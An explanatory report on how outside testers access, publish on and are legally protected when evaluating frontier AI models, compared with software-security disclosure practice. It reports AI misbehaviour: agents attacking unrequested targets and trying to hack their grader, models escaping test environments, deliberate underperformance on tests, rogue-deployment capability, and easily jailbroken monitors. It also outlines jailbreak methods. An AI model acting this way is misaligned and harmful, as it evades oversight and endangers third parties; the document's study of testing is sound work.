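# Access, publication rights and legal protection for outside testers of frontier AI models

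## Who tests frontier models from outside, and what their agreements cover

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Their developers test them for dangerous abilities, like helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and for dangerous behaviour, like deceiving the people who supervise them. Outside testers, also called evaluators, are people and organisations that do this work but are not employed by the developer. Some run their own tests, while others read the developer's evidence and judge whether it supports the developer's claims.

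Developers give different reasons for wanting outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation", meaning that staff who built a model may see what they hope to see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) focuses more on the public. The company shows evaluators information that it will not publish because attackers or competitors could use it, and the evaluators then give the public their conclusions. These purposes call for different agreements, because an evaluator who provides a second opinion need only report to the developer, while one who stands in for the public has to be able to publish even unwelcome findings.

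### Four kinds of tester

The best-known outside testers work under contract. METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI models can do on their own over long tasks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. SecureBio tests how well models solve problems in virology.

Outside testers do different kinds of work. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outside groups run their own tests of autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking. For gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download, it asked outsiders to review its method instead. OpenAI had trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do. Few groups outside the large companies have the infrastructure to repeat that training. The reviewers had the results for several weeks. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to some of their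 recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. It has also asked biology specialists to try their own scenarios on a model version trained to answer every request, and to score how much the answers would help people with different levels of expertise.

Government institutes also test models, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both of which work with OpenAI. In the United States, this testing also requires the developer's consent. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 lets the federal government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, but Newsday reported that developers take part voluntarily.

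A bug bounty is open to more people. The company publishes rules and pays people who report the kinds of flaws it has listed. For AI models, the target is often a jailbreak, an input that bypasses a model's safeguards. The company usually promises not to sue participants who follow the rules it set, but some bounties require secrecy.

Other researchers test models without asking permission. They open an ordinary account, or download the weights where the developer has released them, and publish what they find. An organisation can do this alongside contract work. METR lists fifteen evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. It marks twelve as partnerships, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and three as having no company involvement, all on models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families. The four kinds of tester are therefore four kinds of relationship with a developer,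 and one group of researchers may have several at once.

### When they can test

During training, a developer saves successive versions of a model, called checkpoints. Outside testers can work at this stage only if the developer invites them. OpenAI has given outside organisations early checkpoints since GPT-4, but testers can learn only a limited amount about the training process from a checkpoint. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project at OpenAI that goes further. One of its aims is to find out whether training itself rewards a model for subverting human control.

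Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The developer then summarised their results in the system card, a document published with the model that describes its tests and risks. Contract testers and government institutes can test at this stage and can get more access than ordinary users. OpenAI has given some of them models with fewer safeguards, and some the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer. Reading this reasoning can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test.

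Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version is too late and too narrow. Developers use new models internally, often long before the public does, and a misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) could do serious harm during that use, for example by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's practices, including whether its monitoring covers every copy in use and what staff do when something looks wrong. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

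Testing during internal use is newer and needs the most trust. In early 2026 METR studied models inside OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, with their cooperation. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the main conclusion was that models at each company had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "minimal" rogue deployment, in which a model runs to pursue its own goals. David Rein, a tester whom METR placed inside Anthropic, found overly broad permissions, unmonitored cloud jobs, and monitoring systems that were trivial to jailbreak. Rein also found the models very bad at key parts of the process. An outsider with an ordinary account could have measured some of that incompetence, but could not have learned much about the permissions or the unmonitored jobs.

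Anyone can test a model after its release, and this is the only stage open to most bounty participants and to everyone who works without permission. These testers examine the product people actually use, but their findings come too late to affect the decision to release it.

### What an agreement settles

Contracts differ from company to company and from year to year. Most of what matters to a tester falls under seven terms:

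- Access, meaning which models, documents and staff the tester can reach. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team access close to an employee's.
- Confidentiality, or what the tester must keep secret. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, this includes the terms of the contract itself.
- Company review of a draft before publication. OpenAI checks drafts for confidential material and factual errors.
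- Redaction or approval, that is, whether the company may cut parts of a report or stop all of it. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR could tell readers whether its findings depended on what was missing.
- Timing, both of the work and of publication. The project in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives that research group six weeks on site.
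- Payment. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though by its own account pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.
- Liability, which covers who bears the cost if a test causes damage and whether the company may take the tester to court. A typical example is a promise not to sue over testing that stays within agreed limits.

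Liability is the hardest of these for outsiders to learn about. OpenAI's 2025 excerpts cover secrecy and publication at length but don't mention liability. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but it does accept free access and tokens (the units in which developers meter use of a model), and it could not have produced most of its reports without access.

Newer agreements cover more subjects. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, extend to disputes, conflicts of interest and conversations with OpenAI employees. Apollo Research also obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. This matters because a tester under a contract whose terms are secret might be unable to tell anyone that it was refused something important.

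### Why it matters where a finding came from

Suppose a tester finds that a model will plan a cyberattack if the user phrases the request a certain way. Whether the tester may publish this finding depends more on which copy of the model they tested than on how dangerous the finding is.

One of the clauses that OpenAI released treats its non-public models as confidential, along with their outputs and anything the tester creates or discovers by using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the tester's proposed publication date, and each version and snapshot is counted separately. Launching a product therefore lifts this restriction only for the launched version, and results from earlier checkpoints that were never released stay confidential. The clause also requires OpenAI's written approval before any publication.

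Another excerpt, apparently from a different type of agreement, is less restrictive. Confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets, and it does not apply to noncommercial research on the public version. A tester bound by this wording could find a flaw before release, reproduce it on the public product afterwards, and publish the reproduction. The excerpt also exempts information that people on the tester's side developed independently, but only if those people never had access to OpenAI's secrets. An organisation that does both contract and independent work would need to keep the two teams apart to rely on this exception.

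A tester who breaks a promise of secrecy risks a lawsuit for breach of contract and, if the material is a trade secret, a trade secret claim. Someone who only used the public product made no such promise, and US trade secret law does not treat independent discovery or reverse engineering as improper ways to learn a secret. Findings from ordinary use are therefore much harder for a company to suppress. But opening an account usually means accepting terms of service, which may forbid certain tests. The company can close the researcher's account, and it may try claims under laws on unauthorised computer access.

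### From GPT-4 to the September 2026 pledges

METR's list begins on March 17, 2023, with tests of GPT-4 and Claude. METR was then a project of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit. Over the next three years, testing before release became routine at OpenAI and Anthropic, under terms that were mostly not public. An exception came in November 2025, when OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts.

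The incidents of July and August 2026 made those arrangements look inadequate. They involved agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software with little supervision. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the best-known case, named after OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents launched cyberattacks on targets no one had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Meta also disclosed an incident, and by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment and into other organisations' systems. Apollo Research points out that tests on a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

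*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on September 12. In it, he proposes slowing the growth of AI capabilities in three steps. First, companies would take in embedded evaluators, outside testers with lasting access like an employee's, who would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank supervisor answers to a public authority, whereas Anthropic was inviting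 evaluators of its own choosing.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same kind of access that day, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and noted that the company proposing the plan was winning the race it wanted to slow. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who led the study inside the four companies, warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it was too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because no one yet has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If she is right, an evaluator's verdict is worth little unless other people can examine the evidence behind it.

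On September 29, Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and see that problems get fixed. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

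The accord is weaker than the promises Amodei and Altman had made. An external auditor need not have an employee's access, and Mascellino's description of the four layers says the findings go to the board, with no mention of the public. When OpenAI signed its first agreements with embedded assessors in November, it presented them as fulfilling the accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, did not mention Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the program as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

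### Four positions

Some researchers want anyone to be free to test publicly available models and publish the results, with good-faith testers protected from lawsuits and account bans. Developers want to control access and publication, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. Apollo Research and METR favor working inside the companies on negotiated terms, with the right to publish and to tell readers what they could not see or print. Others want the law to require audits whether or not a developer agrees. These positions can overlap. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), for example, proposed legislation covering both audits and embedded evaluators.

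They disagree about whether a company may redact a report, block it, or withdraw from an assessment without telling the public. They also disagree about whether the fixed disclosure deadlines used in software security work for flaws in AI models, who should choose and pay the evaluator, and how candid published evaluations have been.

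## How software security uses disclosure deadlines and embargoes

Outsiders have been finding flaws in other people's software for decades, and the software industry has had to answer many of the questions that now divide AI developers and their testers. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the software should prevent, such as reading another user's files. Publishing a vulnerability warns the people at risk but also helps attackers find it, and often only the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) can repair it. Much of the field therefore uses coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to whoever can fix it, then publishes after an agreed or preset period.

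### From private report to publication

Art Manion, a manager at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), described the disclosure process to the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (Manion, 2018). CERT/CC, a group at Carnegie Mellon University, had by then been helping finders and vendors deal with each other for about thirty years. The testimony lists five phases. First, a finder discovers a flaw. Second, the finder reports it to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, with enough detail to reproduce the problem. Third, the vendor acknowledges the report, checks whether the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is. Fourth, the vendor develops and tests a fix, or a mitigation that blocks the attack without removing the flaw, while the two sides plan the announcement. The fifth phase is publication, when users learn that they need the update and other researchers learn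 how the flaw worked. Manion considered this "largely a solved problem" when it involves one researcher and one vendor.

Vendors do not always reply to reports, which can stall the process early. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, some finders then warn the vendor and publish on their own, while others ask CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC staff try to verify the report, decide whether to take the case and contact the vendor themselves. They start planning publication 45 days after they first try to contact the vendor, even if it has not replied.

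A vendor's refusal to fix a flaw can bring publication sooner. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including other companies' products. If a vendor says it will not issue a patch, the team publishes its report with an assessment of the vendor's response (Project Zero, 2019). The team then treats the flaw as an ordinary bug that anyone may discuss, so a vendor can't keep a finding confidential by dismissing it as harmless.

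The finder keeps the right to publish throughout an embargo. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a vendor may negotiate the publication date but cannot veto publication. It may also submit a statement disputing the finding, which CERT/CC will post even if its own analysts disagree with it. A finder can give up the right to publish by signing a non-disclosure agreement, and CERT/CC advises people to consider the legal implications of such an agreement before they report anything. Under its own *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the security firm VulnCheck refuses to join programs that prohibit publication or try to control its work. It would presumably turn down a contract like the one described earlier, under which a tester needs OpenAI's written approval to publish anything about an unreleased model.

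### How deadlines replaced open-ended secrecy

Before disclosure deadlines existed, someone who found a flaw could keep it secret until the vendor fixed it, however long that took, or publish everything at once, which is called full disclosure.

For over a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers had tried keeping flaws secret until a date set by the vendor alone. They call this "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", a term most people use more broadly. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Such delays would do little harm if only the finder and the vendor knew about the flaw, but Project Zero had growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying many of the same vulnerabilities that researchers reported.

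Full disclosure puts pressure on the vendor but leaves users exposed until a fix arrives. CERT/CC attributes full disclosure partly to too much secrecy. In its experience, people who find a flaw and see no responsible way to publish it often feel they must make it public to force the vendor to act. A deadline gives them another way to apply pressure.

CERT/CC (2000) announced in October of that year on Bugtraq, a security mailing list, that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after receiving them, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for unusual cases. Government Technology reported that Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he also thought that CERT/CC could not have satisfied both camps. It also reported that Elias Levy, who ran Bugtraq, attributed the change to younger staff who had grown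 up with full disclosure. CERT/CC defends the 45-day limit by arguing that large organisations already find it hard to meet, so a shorter one would not realistically help.

### The limits now in force

CERT/CC still uses a 45-day disclosure deadline. Project Zero also sets a well-known limit, as does linux-distros, a private mailing list where the makers of Linux operating systems prepare security updates. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the list's rules.

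| | Usual limit | When the clock starts | What can change the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | First attempt to contact the vendor | Attacks or very serious threats shorten it; changes to a standard or to core parts of an operating system lengthen it |
| Project Zero | 90 days (60 from February 2027, 30 from January 2028) | Report to the vendor | 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw; sooner if the vendor asks or someone else publishes; rare extensions |
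| linux-distros | 14 days | First message to the list | Ends early if someone else publishes |

Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero announced a new disclosure policy, "Full 90", on 13 November 2026. The team had followed a "90 + 30" policy since 2021 (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). A vendor had 90 days to release a fix, and if it met the deadline, Project Zero waited 30 days after the fix before publishing so that users could install the update. A flaw fixed on day 47 became public on day 77, and one fixed on day 90 became public on day 120. Under Full 90, flaws become public on day 90 whether or not the vendor has fixed them. The team also dropped a 14-day grace period for vendors whose patch was nearly ready.

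Project Zero kept an experiment from July 2025, however. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces that the flaw exists, naming the vendor, the product and the date of the report. Willis (2025) explains that a phone maker might use drivers written by a chip company, and the phone's users stay exposed until the phone maker adopts the chip company's fix and passes it on. With early notice, the phone maker knows to expect a fix, and the public can measure how long it took to arrive or notice that it never did. Willis accepted that the notices would bring unwelcome attention to some vendors, but argued that they would not help attackers, because the technical details stay private until the deadline.

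The linux-distros limit is so much shorter because the repair is normally finished before the limit starts to run. Someone who finds a flaw in the kernel, the core of Linux, must tell the kernel's security team and wait for the fix before writing to the list. An embargo then begins, during which everyone who knows about the flaw agrees not to publish it and the list's members prepare updates for their own systems. The organisers prefer embargoes of under seven days. Members may not hint at the flaw in public or warn their own customers, and a member who leaks must tell the others at once and investigate how it happened. When the embargo ends, the finder must publish enough detail for people outside the list to fix the flaw too.

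Solar Designer (2023), the list's organiser, acknowledged in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* that processor flaws often need more than fourteen days, and was glad that finders had handled almost all of them outside the list.

### Spectre and Meltdown

The best-known of those processor flaws are Spectre and Meltdown. A modern processor saves time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and running them early. Running them early leaves traces in the cache, a small area of fast memory, and another program can use those traces to work out data it should not see, including passwords and encryption keys. The flaws affected almost every computer made in the previous twenty years. They were most dangerous in cloud computing, where strangers run programs on the same machine.

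Project Zero reported the flaws to Intel and other companies in June 2017. The usual 90 days were not enough because a repair needed changes to both processors and operating systems, so Project Zero eventually moved the disclosure date to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies. In a letter to Congress, Intel (2018) said it had shared the information in stages. A core group first worked on mitigations. Once these were far enough along, Intel gave some computer makers and cloud providers the information they needed to install them, on condition that they kept it confidential until 9 January.

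Who was told in advance became the main controversy. Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government* names Microsoft, Amazon, Arm and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo, and cites a person familiar with the Chinese cloud company Alibaba who said it knew too. The US Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from news reports on 3 January, and the White House's top cybersecurity official said the National Security Agency had not known either. Smaller cloud companies also had to catch up. Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of one of them, Joyent, complained that others had had "a six-month head start".

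CERT/CC, whose purpose is to coordinate cases like this, found out on 3 January, when the public did. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that none of the seven companies that answered questions from Congress had told CERT/CC or its government counterpart, US-CERT, in advance. Accounts conflict over which companies contacted other parts of the government. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018) quotes Senator John Thune as saying that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before the disclosure, but an Arm executive told the same hearing that Arm had done so too.

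The embargo broke six days early. Manion found that information began to appear publicly in November 2017. Operating system developers were preparing patches, and some outside experts worked out that these had to be for a serious processor flaw. The Register, a British technology news site, published a story on 2 January, and the companies went public the next day. Intel had planned to brief governments before 9 January and said the leak came first. Microsoft runs a program that warns governments five days before a planned disclosure, so its warning would have gone out on 4 January, a day after the companies went public.

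Intel argued that a wider circle would have raised the risk of a leak without producing mitigations any faster. It had seen no sign that attackers were using the flaws, and by the time of the leak it had significant mitigations in place. This is a reasonable defence of involving few engineers, but it does not address the people who have to install updates or give advice. US-CERT first linked to guidance saying that only a new processor would fully remove the flaws, then advised patching instead. Some patches were also faulty. One of Microsoft's first updates for Windows 7 let any user take full control of the machine, and another stopped some computers with AMD processors from starting. Manion attributed such problems to the technical difficulty of the flaws and, in some cases, to lack of time.

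Overall, Manion called the process "reasonably successful" because competitors had cooperated and large providers had protected many users at once. But he thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing a leak, and that a case with so many parties needed a shorter embargo. CERT/CC usually tells more people than Intel did, and Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations it had told, over thirty years and tens of thousands of cases. The companies seem to have accepted part of the criticism. When researchers found new variants of Spectre later in 2018, several companies told the US government more than a month before they told the public.

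### Evidence that deadlines speed up repairs

Project Zero reports that by 29 July 2025 it had set a 90-day deadline on 2,131 vulnerabilities and had published 95 of them before users could get a patch, which it counts as a success rate of 95.5%. Of the 1,927 vulnerabilities after February 2015, when it introduced the 14-day grace period, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period, leaving 60 without a patch. One vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years of reports about the same product. Another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy.

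These numbers are a large improvement on the six months or more that the researchers remember from before, but they are weaker evidence that deadlines caused the improvement. Project Zero did not compare them with figures for similar flaws reported over the same years without a deadline, and vendors had other reasons to get faster, including growing pressure from attackers. The team also admits that some vendors gave its reports priority over reports that had no deadline. Part of the speed may have come from delaying other repairs, some of which may have mattered more.

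A deadline also has a drawback when the vendor misses it, because the flaw becomes public without a fix. Project Zero argued that this barely helps attackers. A typical report describes only one of several flaws that a working attack needs, and a group skilled enough to supply the others could usually manage without the report. The patch also tends to arrive soon after the deadline. The team said that attackers had reused reports published before a patch at about the same rate as those published after one.

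### The surge of AI-found flaws in 2026

That argument relied on attacks being expensive to build, and AI has made them much cheaper. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had found 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. The models wrote working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack) for 948 of them, each of which gives an ordinary user complete control of the machine. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) puts the cost at $1.21 million, or about $1,280 per exploit, whereas hacking contests pay $20,000 to $70,000 for a comparable one. The models had examined only 7% of the kernel's code. However, most of the exploits target typical systems, and only 21 worked in a hardened environment that Google uses for one of its competitions.

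Silvanovich attributes Project Zero's new policy to AI. Several people, including attackers, are now more likely to find the same flaw, so a long embargo protects users less than it used to. Attackers can also use AI to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what a patch repaired. Silvanovich treats the time from patch to attack as roughly zero, which is why Project Zero dropped the 30 days it had allowed for installing updates. Project Zero also now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over whether each one is really fixed.

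Vendors persuaded the team to shorten the deadline in stages. They warned that after an abrupt change, many flaws would be published before vendors had improved their processes. They also thought that staff would rush to fix minor flaws that had a deadline before more serious ones that did not, and that a vendor that could not meet the deadline might stop trying.

The Linux kernel's developers gave up embargoes for most flaws found with AI. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reported the first version of the rule in May 2026, and *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the November revision. Someone who finds a flaw with AI sends the fix through the normal public process, leaving out how to exploit the flaw. They send the full report and the code that triggers the flaw privately to the maintainers,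 the developers responsible for that part of the kernel. The security team had noticed that several researchers tend to report the same AI-found flaw, "often on the same day". It concluded that secrecy "would protect nobody" and would slow the repair.

In *Documentation*, a mailing-list discussion of the earlier version, one project participant disagreed, arguing that a flaw anyone could find is still different from one people know about. Announcing a flaw alerts many more people to something few had noticed. If Silvanovich is right about how quickly attackers can read a patch, leaving the exploit out of the announcement gives users little protection. They remain exposed until the company that supplies their version of Linux ships the fix.

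This delay was visible in October 2026, when The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reported that Ubuntu and Red Hat, two widely used versions of Linux, still lacked fixes for a published flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Anthropic said it had used the flaw to take control of some servers. The same month, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors, apparently sent several unpatched kernel flaws to a public mailing list by mistake, according to Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*, counted six exposed flaws, one of which had a working exploit and no fix in the kernel. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reported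 that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, had decided in September to issue its regular updates every two weeks because AI was finding so many bugs.

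## The case for testing without permission under a safe harbor

Project Zero does not ask a company's permission before looking for flaws in its software. Some AI researchers want the same freedom for everyone who tests a released model. They argue that testers not chosen by a developer will find flaws that chosen testers miss, and that many of them now hold back because a developer could sue them or close their accounts. They propose two protections. A legal safe harbor is a promise or rule that good-faith testing within stated limits will not lead to legal action. A technical safe harbor is a promise that such testing will not lead to account bans or similar blocks.

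### What uninvited testers find

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for both protections. It has 23 authors, some of whom had tested models themselves, and it lists flaws that outsiders found in models already on the market. Some outsiders got past a model's safeguards by writing their request in a language with little training text. Others used the kinds of persuasion that work on people. Several groups showed that customers could remove a model's safeguards undetected through the developer's fine-tuning service, which lets them train the model further on their own examples.

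A developer's safety team is small and the people who use its models are varied, so the team could miss a weakness in a less common language. Inviting outsiders helps, but the company still decides whom to invite and often what they look at. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes OpenAI's network of outside testers, who apply to join and work on projects that OpenAI commissions and assigns to them. Some work as little as five to ten hours a year. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI makes it easier to get into its programs.

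Some findings are unlikely to come from a commissioned test. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, showed with the scientist Gary Marcus that the image generator Midjourney had what they called a "visual plagiarism problem". A company worried about copyright claims has little reason to pay for that study. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Replacing suspended accounts can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and the company may also block the researcher's credit card and email address. In its terms at the time, Midjourney warned anyone who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

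These examples show that uninvited testers find real flaws, but not how many more they would find under a safe harbor. Nobody seems to have compared what invited and uninvited testers find in the same model. These testers also found and published their flaws without a safe harbor, which suggests that the legal threat does not stop everyone.

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, reply that much of the published work comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies they study. Thousands of less well-connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. Longpre and colleagues heard from researchers who waited for someone else to go first, or shared their results only with friends. Some had an incentive to choose milder subjects, such as testing text when images would have been more revealing. This evidence comes from the authors' informal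 conversations with each other and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that it excludes anyone who had already given up. We therefore can't use it to estimate how common the problem is, though it probably understates the problem.

Fear of lawsuits is only part of what discourages outside testers. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre mentioned researchers who worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test, and a safe harbor can do little about that.

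### The legal risks, and how security researchers reduced them

*A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) lists several areas of US law that can cause trouble for people who look for flaws. Three of them matter most for testing AI models.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. It covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and obtains information from it. The government can prosecute, and a company that suffers a loss can sue. For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's rules counted as exceeding authorized access. If it did, a researcher who asked a chatbot a question the rules prohibited might have committed a federal crime.

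The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was entitled to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the phrase applies to people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not to people who misuse information they are entitled to obtain. This helps a researcher who opens an ordinary account and types in prompts that the developer prohibits. But the Court did not decide whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits, or only a technical barrier can. A researcher who returns under a new name after a ban is also in a weaker position than Van Buren, who still had permission to log in.

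In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must be testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to promote security or safety. The policy removed much of the risk of federal prosecution, but it does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing.

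The policy may also leave out a large part of AI research. Someone who tests whether a model discriminates against job applicants, or makes sexual images of real people, is not obviously looking for a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at the bug bounty company HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI but had not received any by January 2026.

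The second law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. Software is copyrighted, so breaking a program's encryption to look for flaws can violate section 1201 even if the researcher copies nothing. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions. Security researchers have won one, but it does not clearly cover AI research on subjects other than security.

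Finally, contract law can restrict testing. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the testing that had uncovered flaws in their models. Because these restrictions come from agreements with the companies, *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's policy don't remove them, and the companies have to do so themselves.

Lawsuits against AI testers have been rare, but companies have been willing to describe testing as hacking. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI tried to have claims dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper had hacked its product to obtain evidence. Security researchers also still receive threats. *Running With Scissors* (2026), the blog of the disclosure project Disclose.io, reported in February that someone who found children's data exposed had been threatened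 with prosecution.

### What a safe harbor clause contains

Companies that want outsiders to look for flaws usually publish a safe harbor. Disclose.io's *Safe Harbor* is standard wording that any organisation can copy. It is a few paragraphs long, and each part deals with a different legal risk.

The company first authorises the research under anti-hacking and anti-circumvention laws. This protects researchers more than a promise not to sue would, because written authorisation also gives them a defence if someone else, including a prosecutor, brings the case. A person can violate the CFAA only by acting without authorisation or going beyond it, and an act counts as circumvention under section 1201 only if the copyright owner did not permit it. The company also promises not to bring or support legal action over "accidental, good-faith violations" of its policy, so a researcher who makes an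 honest mistake does not lose all protection.

The company also waives any terms of service that would interfere with the research, but only "on a limited basis". Researchers may probe the system for their research even if the terms forbid it, but they must still obey the rest of the contract. Without this waiver, a company could authorise the research under the CFAA and then sue for breach of contract.

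Protection depends on good faith, and the standard wording does not say who judges it. GitHub uses similar wording in its bounty program but reserves "the sole right" to decide whether a violation was accidental or in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved the same power when Longpre and colleagues examined their policies. This weakens the promise most when a researcher needs it, because a company embarrassed by a finding can decide that the researcher acted in bad faith. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* advises against letting the company decide alone. It says the two sides should try to agree and, if they cannot, look to accepted practice in the field. It also rules out removing protection retroactively. But HackerOne does not appoint anyone to settle the dispute, so a researcher might still have to defend the work in court.

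The last part of a safe harbor is its scope. It applies to research under a particular policy, which lists the systems people may test and often the kinds of flaws they may look for. Under Disclose.io's wording, it covers only claims the company controls and does not bind third parties. If a third party sues a researcher who followed the policy, the company promises to make that compliance known, but does not promise to pay for a lawyer.

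None of these parts mentions trade secrets. In July 2026, *Running With Scissors* reported that a federal judge had ordered the deletion of published research on exploiting iPhones, on trade secret grounds. As explained earlier, someone who learns a secret only by using a public product has a good defence, but the standard wording gives them no separate promise of protection.

### The 2024 proposal

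By 2024 several AI developers already had safe harbors, but most covered only traditional security problems, such as breaking into another user's account, and not jailbreaks or harmful answers. Longpre and colleagues proposed extending the protection to any behaviour a company's usage policy prohibits. Their model wording for the legal part closely follows the clause above. The main change is that a company should not have sole discretion over what counts as good faith.

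The technical part was newer. A security researcher can often download a program and test it at home, but someone testing ChatGPT or Claude needs an account on the developer's computers. The company can end the research by closing the account, without ever going to court. The proposal therefore asks companies to do four things:

- make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, even when the findings may hurt the company
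- run a research access program with independent and timely review of applications
- offer a transparent appeal when they restrict an account
- restore accounts that turn out to have been doing legitimate research

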